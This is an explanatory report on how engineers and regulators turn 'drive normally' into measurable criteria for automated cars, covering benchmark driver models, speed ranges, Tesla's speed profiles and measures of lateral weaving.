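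UN Regulation No. 157 turns the phrase into numbers for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car along a motorway. The version described in *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) applied below 60 km/h and allowed no lane changes. It sets a minimum following distance for each speed and a threshold for time to collision, which is the gap to another vehicle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

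An annex to the regulation adds two computer models of a competent and careful driver. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2025), in *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval*, explain how assessors use them. The assessor simulates a dangerous situation, such as another car cutting in, once with the automated system and once with a model driver. If the model driver avoids the crash, this suggests that a competent and careful human could have too, and the automated system should do at least as well. Both models can brake but can't steer.

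The competent and careful driver model (CCDM) responds to a cut-in as follows:

1. It ignores the other car while that car stays within 0.375 m of the middle of its own lane.
2. Once the other car moves further out, the model takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, a total of 1.15 seconds.
3. It brakes only if the time to collision is below two seconds. Otherwise it waits.
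4. Its braking builds up to 7.6 m/s² over 0.6 seconds and stays there.

Suppose the model driver is closing on the other car at 10 m/s, and the gap is 25 m when that car leaves its central zone. After 1.15 seconds the gap is 13.5 m and the time to collision is 1.35 seconds, so the model brakes. Matching the other car's speed uses up about 9.5 m, which leaves 4 m. If the gap had been 20 m, the model would have had only 8.5 m left when it started braking and would have crashed. At this closing speed, the boundary between preventable and unpreventable crashes is therefore a gap of about 21 m. Changing the reaction time by a tenth of a second moves that boundary by a metre.

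The other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts the paths of both cars instead of using a fixed zone. It then calculates two scores between 0 and 1. One measures whether the situation calls for defensive driving, and the other measures whether a crash is imminent. While the second score is zero, braking rises in proportion to the first, up to a comfortable 4 m/s². Once a crash looks imminent, the model can brake at up to 6 m/s². This is closer to how people describe careful driving, where a driver eases off early to avoid braking hard later.

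### The model drivers and 38 real near-crashes

Olleja and colleagues tested both models on data from SHRP2, a US study that recorded the everyday driving of more than 3,000 volunteers for up to three years. A search of the database found 685 dangerous cut-ins. An earlier project had reviewed 209 of them and kept 51, removing cases in which the driver steered instead of braking, was distracted or faced no real danger. Olleja and colleagues then dropped 13 more, mostly because of poor video, which left 38 near-crashes.

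For each event, they reconstructed the movements of both cars and removed the human driver's reaction, so the simulated car kept its speed from the moment the driver had begun to brake. Each model then took over when it began braking. With no reaction, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

| Result | CCDM | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | 7 | 28 |
| Braked later, no crash | 24 | 10 |
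| Braked later and crashed | 3 | 0 |
| Did not brake, no crash | 4 | 0 |
| Median difference from the human | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |

The CCDM crashed in three situations that ordinary people had survived. In all three, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast. This may have mattered because the model measures the other car's position but not its sideways speed, so its reaction time is the same whatever that speed is. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane is 0.85 m from the lane line on each side. If it drifts across at 0.4 m/s, it has just reached the line when the CCDM's 1.15-second reaction time is up. At 1.2 m/s, it is already 0.9 m into the next lane. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the CCDM can't count as competent and careful in near-crashes.

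The Fuzzy Safety Model avoided every crash, but they consider it overly careful. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human, and in one it braked for a car two lanes away. In an earlier test on ordinary German motorway traffic, Mattas and colleagues (2022) found that the model reacted to cars that never left their lanes. An overcautious benchmark can also be unfair to a manufacturer. If the model slows for a slight drift that a careful human would ignore, it may avoid a later crash that no human could have prevented.

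The way the near-crashes were collected complicates both verdicts.

Every driver in the sample avoided a crash, so a model that crashes even occasionally will look worse than they do. The sample probably also misses the most careful drivers, because SHRP2 found its events partly through signs such as hard braking. A driver who eased off two seconds earlier might never have triggered a recording. The CCDM's three crashes are still a serious fault in a safety benchmark, but the case that the Fuzzy Safety Model is too careful seems weaker.

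### The British Act and the new global rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to reach "a level of safety equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent" human drivers, according to a report for the Department for Transport by Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues. The Act leaves the detail to a Statement of Safety Principles. Csuvar and colleagues recommend spelling out outcome measures for the standard in detail, and call for more research on how to communicate both the Statement and the benchmark.

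A level of safety also doesn't specify a way of driving. A car that crawled along every street at 25 km/h might be as safe as a careful and competent driver, but few passengers would call its driving normal. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) makes a related criticism of simulated tests, which mostly check whether the car avoids collisions, and proposes a framework that evaluates behaviour more broadly. It lists ten qualities of a careful and competent driver, including patience, anticipation and communication, and each would need its own proxy.

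The UN has also moved towards a standard expressed in words. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the draft, whose central requirement is that the system perform "at least at the level of a competent and careful human driver". GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the official session reports, records that the rules rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after release and a safety case (a documented argument that the car is safe).

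The rules consist of two legal instruments, a Global Technical Regulation and UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but Regulation No. 185 is still a draft. Countries have six months to object from the formal notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will become binding after that period, in late January 2027 at the earliest.

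Officials are still drafting the guidance on what "competent and careful" means. In May 2026 the UK proposed that each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the concept (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). A manufacturer could use a reference driver, like the models in Regulation No. 157, or assess the car's behaviour directly. A related draft amendment on GlobalAutoRegs adds that no approach is presumed better and that manufacturers should account for national differences. Two manufacturers could therefore meet the same requirement with different numerical criteria, provided each can defend its choice. The forum will consider the guidance in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document*, 2026).

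### Written principles or fixed numbers

The main argument for using words rather than numbers is that words cover situations nobody listed in advance. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues find that existing driver models tend to apply to a narrow set of situations and are largely unrelated to one another. They prefer to define good driving by what society expects of drivers, within the car's physical limits. Numbers can also have side effects. If an insurer sets premiums by how often a driver brakes hard, the driver has a reason to avoid hard braking, even though it is a common way to prevent a collision.

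D'Amato and colleagues offer three written rules in order of priority: the car must maintain its duty of care to all road users, actively avoid harm, and follow the traffic code. The ordering settles some conflicts that a single limit can't. For example, a car that crosses a lane line to avoid a pedestrian breaks the lowest rule to satisfy a higher one.

But written rules can also miss faults. The US model traffic code that they quote requires drivers to stay "as nearly as practicable entirely within a single lane". Of the ten imagined drives, drive 6, which moved 0.8 m over for a cyclist, rightly passes this rule. Drive 10 also passes despite its weaving, because a car 1.8 m wide can weave 0.6 m to each side without leaving a 3.5 m lane. Broader principles can be even vaguer. Under one international standard, drivers should "show respect and kindness to other road users", and Fraade-Blanar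 and colleagues concede that the standard's principles give little practical guidance.

D'Amato and colleagues acknowledge that a "reasonable and prudent" following distance has to become a value the car can maintain. They would judge the programmer's choice of that value by the reasonableness standard that applies to human drivers. So the disagreement is largely about who chooses the value, and whether it belongs in the regulation or in the manufacturer's files.

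An advantage of publishing a number is that other people can show it is wrong. Olleja and colleagues could test the CCDM on 38 recordings and find its fault because the regulation specifies 0.375 m, 1.15 seconds and two seconds. They couldn't have tested the phrase "competent and careful" in the same way. They propose improving the models, for instance by adding a measure of urgency such as the other car's lateral speed. They also note that the regulation doesn't explain where its values come from, although a document from the Japanese car industry gives some background. Engineers can't easily tell when a threshold should change if they don't know why it was chosen.

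It seems sensible to record both a written definition of "drive normally" and the number. The definition might be "as attentive, sober drivers usually drive on this street in these conditions, within the law, and more slowly where people may step out". On the shopping street, that rules out 56 km/h at any time of day and probably 48 km/h while the children are leaving school. It doesn't determine whether the car should do 38 or 42 km/h, but a passenger who finds the result too slow could at least see which part of the definition she disagrees with.

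## Choosing the speed range

The written definition suggested for the shopping street rules out some speeds but doesn't determine whether the car should drive at 38 or 42 km/h. A criterion needs exact figures for the lowest and highest acceptable speeds. An engineer can take them from the posted limit, the measured speeds of other traffic, the range the car can handle, or the passenger.

The posted limit is legally binding, and passengers can read it. But it sets only a maximum speed, which is usually the same in sunshine and in snow. The car also has to detect the limit correctly. If it mistakes a 50 km/h sign for an 80, its maximum will be 30 km/h too high.

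To measure other traffic, engineers record the speeds of cars that have a clear road ahead. The 85th percentile is the speed that 85% of these cars do not exceed. American traffic engineers have long used it as a guide when setting limits, assuming that most drivers choose a reasonable speed. It suits "drive normally" because it describes what people do on that road. However, it includes drivers who break the law, and it can drift. If half the cars on a road became automated and all of them drove at the 85th percentile, the next survey would find a higher typical speed even though no human driver had sped up.

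A speed criterion should stay within what the car can handle, but the car's own range doesn't show which speeds suit a particular road. According to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of its US owner's manual, a driver can switch on the company's driver-assistance system at any speed below 85 mph (140 km/h). That limit is the same outside a school as on a motorway. The range of 5 to 7 m/s in the model car's hints was similarly tied to one car and its track.

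The passenger can name a speed, or a margin above the limit, and check the result on the speedometer. She also knows what she finds comfortable. But she may choose an illegal speed, and a margin that suits one road may not suit the next. Driving 15 km/h over the limit exceeds it by 15% on a 100 km/h road and by 50% on a 30 km/h street.

### One road and four ranges

Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026) describes a drive in Quebec on a road with a 50 km/h limit. Fred Lambert, the site's editor, was demonstrating Tesla's system when the car reached 78 km/h and a police officer pulled him over. Lambert would have liked a ceiling of 15 km/h above the limit, or 65 km/h.

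Suppose a survey of 20 cars on that road found these speeds in km/h:

43, 47, 49, 51, 52, 53, 54, 55, 56, 57, 57, 58, 59, 60, 60, 61, 62, 65, 69, 74

Seventeen of the 20 drivers broke the limit. The 85th percentile is 62 km/h, because 17 cars were at or below that speed. If the engineer sets the floor at the 15th percentile, the range based on traffic is 49 to 62 km/h. For the range based on the limit, she can reuse the earlier criterion of 40 to 50 km/h.

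The table applies each range to six drives, of which only the last is real. For simplicity, each drive has a single speed.

| Drive | Speed (km/h) | Limit: 40 to 50 | Traffic: 49 to 62 | Car: 0 to 140 | Passenger: up to 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowed for children beside the road | 32 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Crawled along the empty road | 32 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Stayed just under the limit | 48 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
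| Kept up with traffic | 58 | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Went faster than most traffic | 64 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Lambert's Tesla | 78 | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The range based on the speed limit and the range based on traffic overlap only between 49 and 50 km/h. The choice between them is mostly about whether to measure a drive against how people should drive or how they do drive. The car's range accepts all six drives, including the one that led to the ticket. Lambert's number rejects that drive but sets no minimum speed, so it accepts the crawl.

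An engineer could use the lowest of the ceilings, which here is 50 km/h. The passenger could then ask for less than the limit but never more. Lambert would object, since he thinks nobody wants a car that does exactly 50 while the traffic around it does 60. But the lower ceiling shortens braking distance, which grows with the square of speed. Braking from 65 km/h takes about 1.7 times the distance needed from 50, and braking from 78 takes about 2.4 times.

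Of the two drives at 32 km/h, most passengers would accept the one where the car slowed for children and object to the one where it went that slowly on an empty road. A minimum speed can't distinguish them, because their speeds are identical.

### Excusing a low speed

Foretellix's *Slow Driving Checker* documents a program that handles this with a list of exceptions. Foretellix makes software for testing automated cars. Its checker opens an interval when the car drops below a set fraction of the speed limit without an excuse, and closes the interval when the car speeds up or an excuse appears. By default it then issues a warning. An engineer can change any of these values:

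| Parameter | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `speed_limit_factor_threshold` | 0.75 | Below this fraction of the limit, the car is slow |
| `speed_limit_threshold_tolerance` | 5 km/h | The car must exceed the threshold by this much to end the interval |
| `min_absolute_speed_threshold` | 5 km/h | Below this speed, the checker ignores the car |
| `debounce_start_time` | 0 s | How long the car must be slow before an interval starts |
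| `max_acceleration_threshold` | 0.5 m/s² | No interval starts while the car is gaining speed faster than this |
| `max_acceleration_threshold_tolerance` | 0.5 m/s² | Added to the previous value to end an interval, making 1 m/s² |
| `debounce_acceleration_end_time` | 0 s | How long that acceleration must last to end an interval |
| `lat_acceleration_magnitude_threshold` | 2 m/s² | Sideways acceleration above this excuses a low speed |
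| `relevant_objects_detection_range` | 75 m | How near an object must be to excuse a low speed |

One more parameter, `log_level`, only controls how much detail the program records.

On a 50 km/h road, a slow interval starts when the car drops below 37.5 km/h and ends when it gets back to 42.5 km/h. With a single threshold, a car hovering around 37.5 km/h would set off repeated warnings.

The checker can excuse a low speed because of a curve, a slow vehicle ahead, a pedestrian or other object nearby, a traffic light, a stop or yield sign, a junction or roundabout, or the car's own turn indicator. It therefore excuses the car that slowed to 32 km/h for children, provided they are within 75 m, and flags the one that crawled along the empty road. It would also excuse drive 5 in the earlier table, which the 40 km/h floor wrongly rejected.

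The exception for curves can excuse a car at one speed but not at a lower speed in the same bend. Sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend. In a bend with a 35 m radius, a car doing 32 km/h has a sideways acceleration of about 2.3 m/s², which is enough to excuse its speed. At 25 km/h, it is only 1.4 m/s², and the checker flags the car unless another exception applies. Flagging the slower car seems right on a dry road but wrong on an icy one, and the list has no exception for ice, rain or fog.

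Other exceptions are probably too broad. On a shopping street in the daytime, there is nearly always a pedestrian within 75 m, and because the checker measures that distance in a straight line, even someone well behind the car might count. A car could therefore crawl along the whole street without a warning. An engineer could shorten the distance to 30 m or count only people ahead of the car and near its path, but then the checker would again fail some sensible slowing.

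A stopped car, or one creeping along at 4 km/h, also escapes the checker. A separate check has to cover needless stopping.

### How Tesla replaced a number with five names

Tesla's system still needs a driver to supervise it, so a driver rather than a passenger chooses the speed. According to Tesla's US manual in April 2025, the driver could set a "Max Speed Offset", a percentage above the detected limit, and could also choose a profile called Chill, Standard or Hurry.

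Tesla began releasing version 14 of the software on 7 October 2025, with a new, slower profile called Sloth (Tesla Oracle, *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’*, 2025). A faster profile, Mad Max, returned soon afterwards in version 14.1.2. In version 14.1.4, the steering-wheel scroll button now selects a profile "rather than your precise max speed offset selection", according to the release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025) under the date 23 November.

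A reviewer at Teslarati found that Tesla had adjusted the profiles too far in version 14.2.1, leaving a large gap between neighbouring ones. Hurry now seemed to go no more than 10 mph over the limit on highways, and switching to it from Mad Max made the car brake abruptly.

In January 2026, Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) reported that Tesla had defined all the profiles in its manual for the first time. The default is now Sloth. The definitions amount to this:

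| Profile | Tesla's definition |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and makes minimal lane changes |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and adjusts to the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lanes more often |
| Mad Max | Drives more quickly than Hurry and changes lanes more often |

Only the definition of Sloth gives a speed that a program could check. Even that varies a little, since an August 2026 copy of Tesla's Model 3 manual has "at or below" the limit instead of "under" it. The definition of Standard contains the word "normal", so it doesn't explain what normal driving means in a Tesla.

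Lambert got his ticket in July 2026, less than two minutes after switching the system on. He says he was using the Standard profile. His dashcam footage shows that the system was active and that he wasn't pressing the accelerator, but it doesn't show which profile was selected. He accepts responsibility for the ticket but objects to losing the means of preventing it. His preferred 65 km/h would still have been illegal, though he believes police in Quebec generally tolerate 10 to 20 km/h over the limit.

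According to an owner's forum post, *FSD v14 max speed workaround helpful in bad conditions*, a driver can still set a fixed speed cap while parked, and version 14 will not exceed it. The lowest available cap is 50 mph (80 km/h), so it would not have helped Lambert.

In early August 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, made clear that the company had no plans to bring the old setting back. ITHome, a Chinese technology site, reported on 5 August that the profiles could change from one update to the next, sometimes drastically. Some owners found Standard too fast, and others found that Mad Max sometimes drove below the limit. Some said they often had to take over because the speed was wrong. None of these individual complaints compares the same road before and after an update, so they could partly reflect differences in roads and traffic.

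The profiles changed again in November 2026. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes for version 15, which list "improved speed handling for each driver profile" but give no speeds.

### When the number disappeared

SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* dates the removal of the old setting to July 2026. That can't be right for cars running version 14, because Tesla's release notes already described the change in November 2025. Lambert also dates it to the release of version 14 in October 2025. SlashGear may have confused the date of the removal with the date of Lambert's article.

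The change didn't reach every car at once. Teslarati's *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’* describes it as affecting cars with AI4, Tesla's newer onboard computer. In August 2026, Tesla's manual for Model S cars built between 2012 and 2020 still included Max Speed Offset. In November 2026, Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »* reported that the notice about the scroll button was in an update that also brought a reduced version 14 to cars with the older computer, so drivers of those cars may not have lost the number until then.

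It is unconfirmed whether drivers in China can both choose a driving style and adjust the top speed. Tesla began a gradual release there on 4 December 2026. The description of a video published that day by 王工拆车 (2026), *特斯拉辅助驾驶FSD推送，五种驾驶风格随心切换*, says drivers can choose among five styles and adjust the top speed with the scroll button. Tesla's announcement, as covered in ITHome's *6.4 万元特斯拉 TAD 辅助驾驶面向中国大陆车主分批推送* and Global Times' *Tesla to roll out driver-assistance features in China*, describes lane changes, route selection and turns but no speed settings. The combination is plausible because Tesla has kept an adjustable maximum speed in Europe.

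### Sweden's objection to the number

Tesla's June 2026 manual for the Dutch market describes a "Speed Offset" instead of speed profiles. The driver sets the offset as a fixed percentage above the detected limit and can raise or lower the maximum speed with the scroll button. An optional setting also lets the system adjust the maximum based on what its cameras detect.

The Swedish Transport Administration wanted the offset removed and recommended a vote against the system if Tesla kept it. The agency wrote to the EU's Technical Committee on Motor Vehicles on 30 April 2026, according to Electrek's *Sweden tells EU to reject Tesla ‘FSD’ unless speeding is removed*. Reuters reported the letter in June, in a story carried by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-driving Tech in Europe over Speeding Concerns*, and quoted the agency's argument that systematic speeding by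 automated systems could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation.

Tesla compromised in November, and the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved changes to the system and a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving. Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that the largest offset fell from 50% to 10% and that the setting now resets to zero at the start of every trip. Germany had made the 10% cap a condition of its support. Sweden still wanted a cap of zero, and Lautier expected the EU vote in December at the earliest.

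The table shows the highest speed each offset allows, alongside the margin Lambert wanted:

| Speed limit (km/h) | Lambert's 15 km/h | Europe's old maximum, 50% | Europe's new maximum, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 45 | 45 | 33 |
| 50 | 65 | 75 | 55 |
| 100 | 115 | 150 | 110 |

Even the old European maximum, which Sweden considered unacceptable, comes to 75 km/h on a road like Lambert's. His car was travelling at 78 km/h in a profile that Tesla describes as normal.

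### Tesla's reasons

In a post quoted in EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*, Elluswamy called maximum-speed control "an anti pattern". An anti-pattern is a common solution that tends to cause more trouble than it prevents. He added that Tesla was trying to get better at learning what users want without being told.

There is a reasonable case for letting the car choose its speed instead of having the driver set a ceiling. A ceiling chosen for one road can be wrong on the next, so the driver has to keep correcting it. According to the US manual, the system considers the posted limit, navigation data, the speed of nearby vehicles and records from other Teslas, which a driver can't weigh on every street. Even with a ceiling, the car still has to choose a speed below it. Speed also affects lane changes. A car with a low ceiling might start to overtake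 a lorry and then be too slow to finish promptly, so it makes some sense for one setting to control both.

A reviewer at The Driven, who tested version 14 in Australia in June 2026, said its two main improvements were the profiles and better behaviour at the start and end of trips. Together, they let him finish more than half of his journeys without touching a control. Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode’s killer feature* reports that Elluswamy has suggested Mad Max is meant for tedious traffic, and no single top speed would describe that kind of driving.

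But Tesla could keep letting drivers set a maximum speed while the software learns their preferences. According to ITHome, many owners want roughly this, with the profile controlling the driving style and the driver controlling the speed. To learn from corrections, the car also has to get the speed wrong first, and in Lambert's case the mistake led to a fine.

### A number the driver can check

Standard gave Lambert nothing to compare the car's speed with, whereas a ceiling of 65 km/h would have let him see on the speedometer that the car was going too fast. Tesla's definition has the car match the flow of traffic, so 78 km/h might even have fitted it if the traffic around him had been doing 75. The definition is too loose for anyone to show that the car broke it.

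Tesla's software seems to contain a more exact answer, though the driver can't see it. According to the November 2025 release notes, "the more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed", which suggests that each profile has a maximum speed for a given situation.

A manufacturer can change a number too, as Tesla did in Europe. Lautier notes that no release note mentioned the reset to zero, but a driver who opens the setting can see it, and anyone can work out that the highest speed on a 100 km/h road has fallen from 150 to 110 km/h. When Tesla adjusts Standard, however, the word on the screen stays the same, and owners are left to argue about whether the car has become faster.

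A style name can also cover settings unrelated to speed. Version 15 made driver-attention monitoring less strict in the faster profiles. Someone who chooses Hurry to save a few minutes may not realise that the car will also be more tolerant when she looks away from the road.

A maximum speed doesn't cover following distance, lane changes or the other things that make driving feel normal, and few drivers would want to set a number for each. Tesla could keep the five profile names and display the maximum speed that the chosen profile currently allows, with an option to lower it. Whenever an update changes a profile, the release notes could list the old and new maximums for a few typical roads.

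## Choosing a limit on lateral oscillation

Among the ten imagined drives, a limit on the greatest deviation couldn't distinguish the car that moved over for a cyclist from the car that wove from side to side. A speed range couldn't either, because the two cars averaged 44 and 45 km/h. The criterion needs a measure of repeated sideways movement, and engineers can choose from several.

Suppose the car records its lateral deviation n times, as d₁ to dₙ, with a time Δt between readings. These are the usual candidates:

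| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Peak deviation | The largest dᵢ, ignoring its sign |
| Average offset | m = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)/n |
| Standard deviation | The square root of the average of (dᵢ − m)² |
| Crossings | The number of times d changes sign |
| Lateral speed | (dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ)/Δt |
| Lateral acceleration | The change in lateral speed between readings, divided by Δt |
| Lateral jerk | The change in lateral acceleration between readings, divided by Δt |

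The formula for acceleration works on a straight road but not in a bend, where a car that stays exactly on its line has no lateral speed but its passengers feel a sideways push. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler et al., 2026) calculates lateral acceleration by multiplying the car's speed by its yaw rate, which is how fast it turns in radians per second. At 10 m/s and 0.2 rad/s, the lateral acceleration is 2 m/s².

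The next table applies the measures to six imagined drives, each lasting a minute on a straight road:

| Drive | Peak deviation (m) | Crossings | Standard deviation (m) | Peak lateral speed (m/s) | Peak lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Peak lateral jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays 0.6 m to the right | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drifts slowly from the line to 0.6 m right | 0.6 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
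| Moves 0.8 m over for a cyclist and back, in 8 s | 0.8 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Weaves 0.6 m to each side every 4 s | 0.6 | 30 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Weaves 0.3 m to each side every 4 s, but 0.4 m right of the line | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 1.2 |
| Trembles 0.03 m to each side every second | 0.03 | 120 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 1.2 | 7.4 |

Peak deviation is greatest for the car that made room for a cyclist. The number of line crossings is highest for the 3 cm tremble and zero for the weave that stays to the right of the line. The standard deviation is almost the same for the slow drift as for the car that made room for the cyclist. For a car that spends the whole minute 0.6 m off its line, the standard deviation, lateral speed, acceleration and jerk are all zero. The criterion needs a limit on average offset or peak deviation to detect a constant offset like this.

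The count of crossings is more useful if the program counts crossings of the car's own average position and ignores any swing that stays within, say, 0.2 m of it. Both weaving cars then score about 30, and none of the others scores more than one.

*Characterizing and Comparing the ADS Maneuver Execution Subsystem Performance of Two Vehicles* (Gopiao, 2023) uses related measures for two full-size automated cars: the average, largest and root mean square distance from a set path. The square of the root mean square equals the square of the average offset plus the square of the standard deviation, so a high root mean square could mean that the car kept to one side of the path, weaved, or both. The tests included a slalom, in which a car that followed its path perfectly would swing from side to side with zero deviation. All measures based on d therefore depend on a sensible reference line.

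*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the lane-keeping rule in the second version of NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned driving in simulation. Outside junctions, a car fails if it stays more than 0.5 m from the centreline for two consecutive seconds. Of the six drives, the steady offset, the slow drift and the car that passed the cyclist fail. Both weaving cars pass, because neither stays beyond 0.5 m for two seconds at a time. The rule may be a reasonable one against drifting, but oscillation needs a separate limit.

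### The size and speed of a swing

A smooth weave follows a sine curve:

d = A sin(2πft)

Here A is the greatest distance from the line, f is the number of full cycles per second (in hertz, Hz) and t is the time. The rate of change of d is the lateral speed, 2πfA cos(2πft), which peaks at 2πfA as the car crosses the line. The rate of change of that speed is the lateral acceleration, which peaks at (2πf)²A at the far ends of the swing. The rate of change of acceleration is the jerk, which peaks at (2πf)³A. If a car weaves twice as often without going any further from the line, its peak lateral speed doubles, its peak acceleration quadruples and its peak jerk increases eightfold.

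Two swings show how badly a limit on deviation alone can go wrong:

| | Quick swing | Slow swing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to each side, A | 0.29 m | 1.0 m |
| Frequency, f | 1 Hz | 0.07 Hz |
| Time for a full cycle | 1 s | 14 s |
| Peak lateral speed | 1.8 m/s | 0.44 m/s |
| Peak lateral acceleration | 11 m/s² | 0.19 m/s² |
| Peak lateral jerk | 72 m/s³ | 0.09 m/s³ |
| Limit of 0.3 m on deviation | Pass | Fail |

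The car that passes would throw its passengers about with a sideways acceleration greater than that of gravity, which is probably more than ordinary road tyres have the grip to produce. The car that fails moves so gently that a passenger reading a book might not notice. A limit on lateral acceleration would fail the first car and pass the second, but that isn't quite right either, because a car 1.8 m wide that swings 1.0 m from the middle of a 3.5 m lane crosses the lane line by 15 cm.

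Limiting both lateral deviation and lateral speed catches slow weaves as well as fast ones. With limits of 0.3 m and 0.5 m/s, a weave reaches both at the same amplitude when its frequency is 0.5/(2π × 0.3), or about 0.27 Hz (one cycle every 3.8 seconds). A slower weave exceeds the deviation limit first, and a faster one exceeds the lateral speed limit first.

### The model car's hints contradict each other

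Baumann and colleagues' hints for their model car use both of those figures, with 0.3 m as the threshold for oscillation and 0.5 m/s as the threshold for high lateral speed. The problem is another hint, under which a swing counts as negligible if either it stays within 0.3 m or its lateral speed stays below 0.5 m/s.

Because of the "or", only one of the two figures has to be small:

| Swing | Peak lateral speed (m/s) | Lateral speed | Oscillating | Negligible with "or" | Negligible with "and" |
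|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.29 m at 1 Hz | 1.8 | High | No | Yes | No |
| 1.0 m at 0.07 Hz | 0.44 | Not high | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.6 m at 0.25 Hz | 0.94 | High | Yes | No | No |
| 0.1 m at 0.25 Hz | 0.16 | Not high | No | Yes | Yes |

The quick swing has more than three times the lateral speed that counts as high, yet it also counts as negligible. The slow swing counts as both oscillating and negligible. The printed hints include no rule for which label takes precedence, so the language model has to choose. This may partly explain why the hints improved the models' scores on oscillation so little.

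Changing "or" to "and" removes both contradictions. The hints would also need to cover negative values for a program to apply them literally. A deviation of −0.6 m isn't "above 0.3m", although the car is just as far from the line as at 0.6 m. In the printed example, the language model allowed for the sign by itself.

### Readings half a second apart

The model car's two-second log contains one reading about every half second. To show an oscillation, a recording needs more than two readings per cycle, so these readings can't reliably show anything faster than 1 Hz. The table gives the deviation that the log would contain for a car swinging 0.29 m to each side:

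| Actual swing | 0 s | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 1.5 s | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Hz, first reading at the far end | 0.29 | −0.29 | 0.29 | −0.29 | Oscillation |
| 1 Hz, first reading on the line | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Perfect driving |
| 1.9 Hz, first reading at the far end | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.17 | A slow return to the line |
| 2 Hz, first reading at the far end | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | A straight path, slightly off the line |

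The 1.9 Hz swing produces the same readings as a gentle one at 0.1 Hz. Engineers call this aliasing, and no calculation on the deviations alone can undo it.

The printed example of abnormal driving is right at the 1 Hz limit, since the deviation changes sign at every reading. The car has to average 2.4 m/s sideways to get from −0.6 m to 0.6 m in half a second, but the highest lateral speed in the log is 1.21 m/s. A 1 Hz oscillation with an amplitude of 0.63 m would fit the readings and reach about 4 m/s between them. Even if the figures are only illustrative, the peak lateral speed in such sparse readings can be far below the car's true peak.

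The log is also too short to show slow oscillation. It covers two seconds, a seventh of the 14-second swing, so the swing would look like drift to one side. A better design would calculate the measures from every position the car records over about half a minute and pass the results to the language model.

More frequent readings, however, amplify measurement errors. If each position can be wrong by 1 cm in either direction and the readings are 0.1 seconds apart, the errors for a car on a perfectly straight path can reach 0.2 m/s in lateral speed, 4 m/s² in acceleration and 80 m/s³ in jerk. Engineers therefore smooth the data before they calculate jerk, but this also flattens some real oscillation. A jerk threshold means little without the sampling rate and the amount of smoothing.

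### Limits based on human drivers

Research on alcohol and drugs can suggest a threshold. Impaired drivers tend to weave more within their lane, which researchers measure by the standard deviation of lateral position. An engineer could set a limit above most sober drives and below most impaired ones. Some sober people steer less steadily than others, so the two groups overlap, and any limit will accept some impaired drives and reject some sober ones. For a sinusoidal weave, the standard deviation is the swing to each side divided by √2, so a limit of 0.2 m would allow swings of up to 0.28 m.

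Regulations and road-safety research offer limits on jerk. *Lateral Jerk (LatJ)*, an entry in criticality-metrics' online catalogue of traffic-safety measures, lists 0.5 g/s (4.9 m/s³), which it attributes to UN Regulation No. 79 on steering equipment, and 0.1 g/s (0.98 m/s³) for safety in curves, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The car that wove 0.6 m every four seconds reached 2.3 m/s³, which is within the first limit but over the second, while the 3 cm tremble exceeds both.

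The most widely used comfort limits for automated driving come from nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a planner paper from 2022, and Zhu and colleagues both list them:

| Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|
| Braking | 4.05 m/s² |
| Forward acceleration | 2.40 m/s² |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² |
| Yaw rate | 0.95 rad/s |
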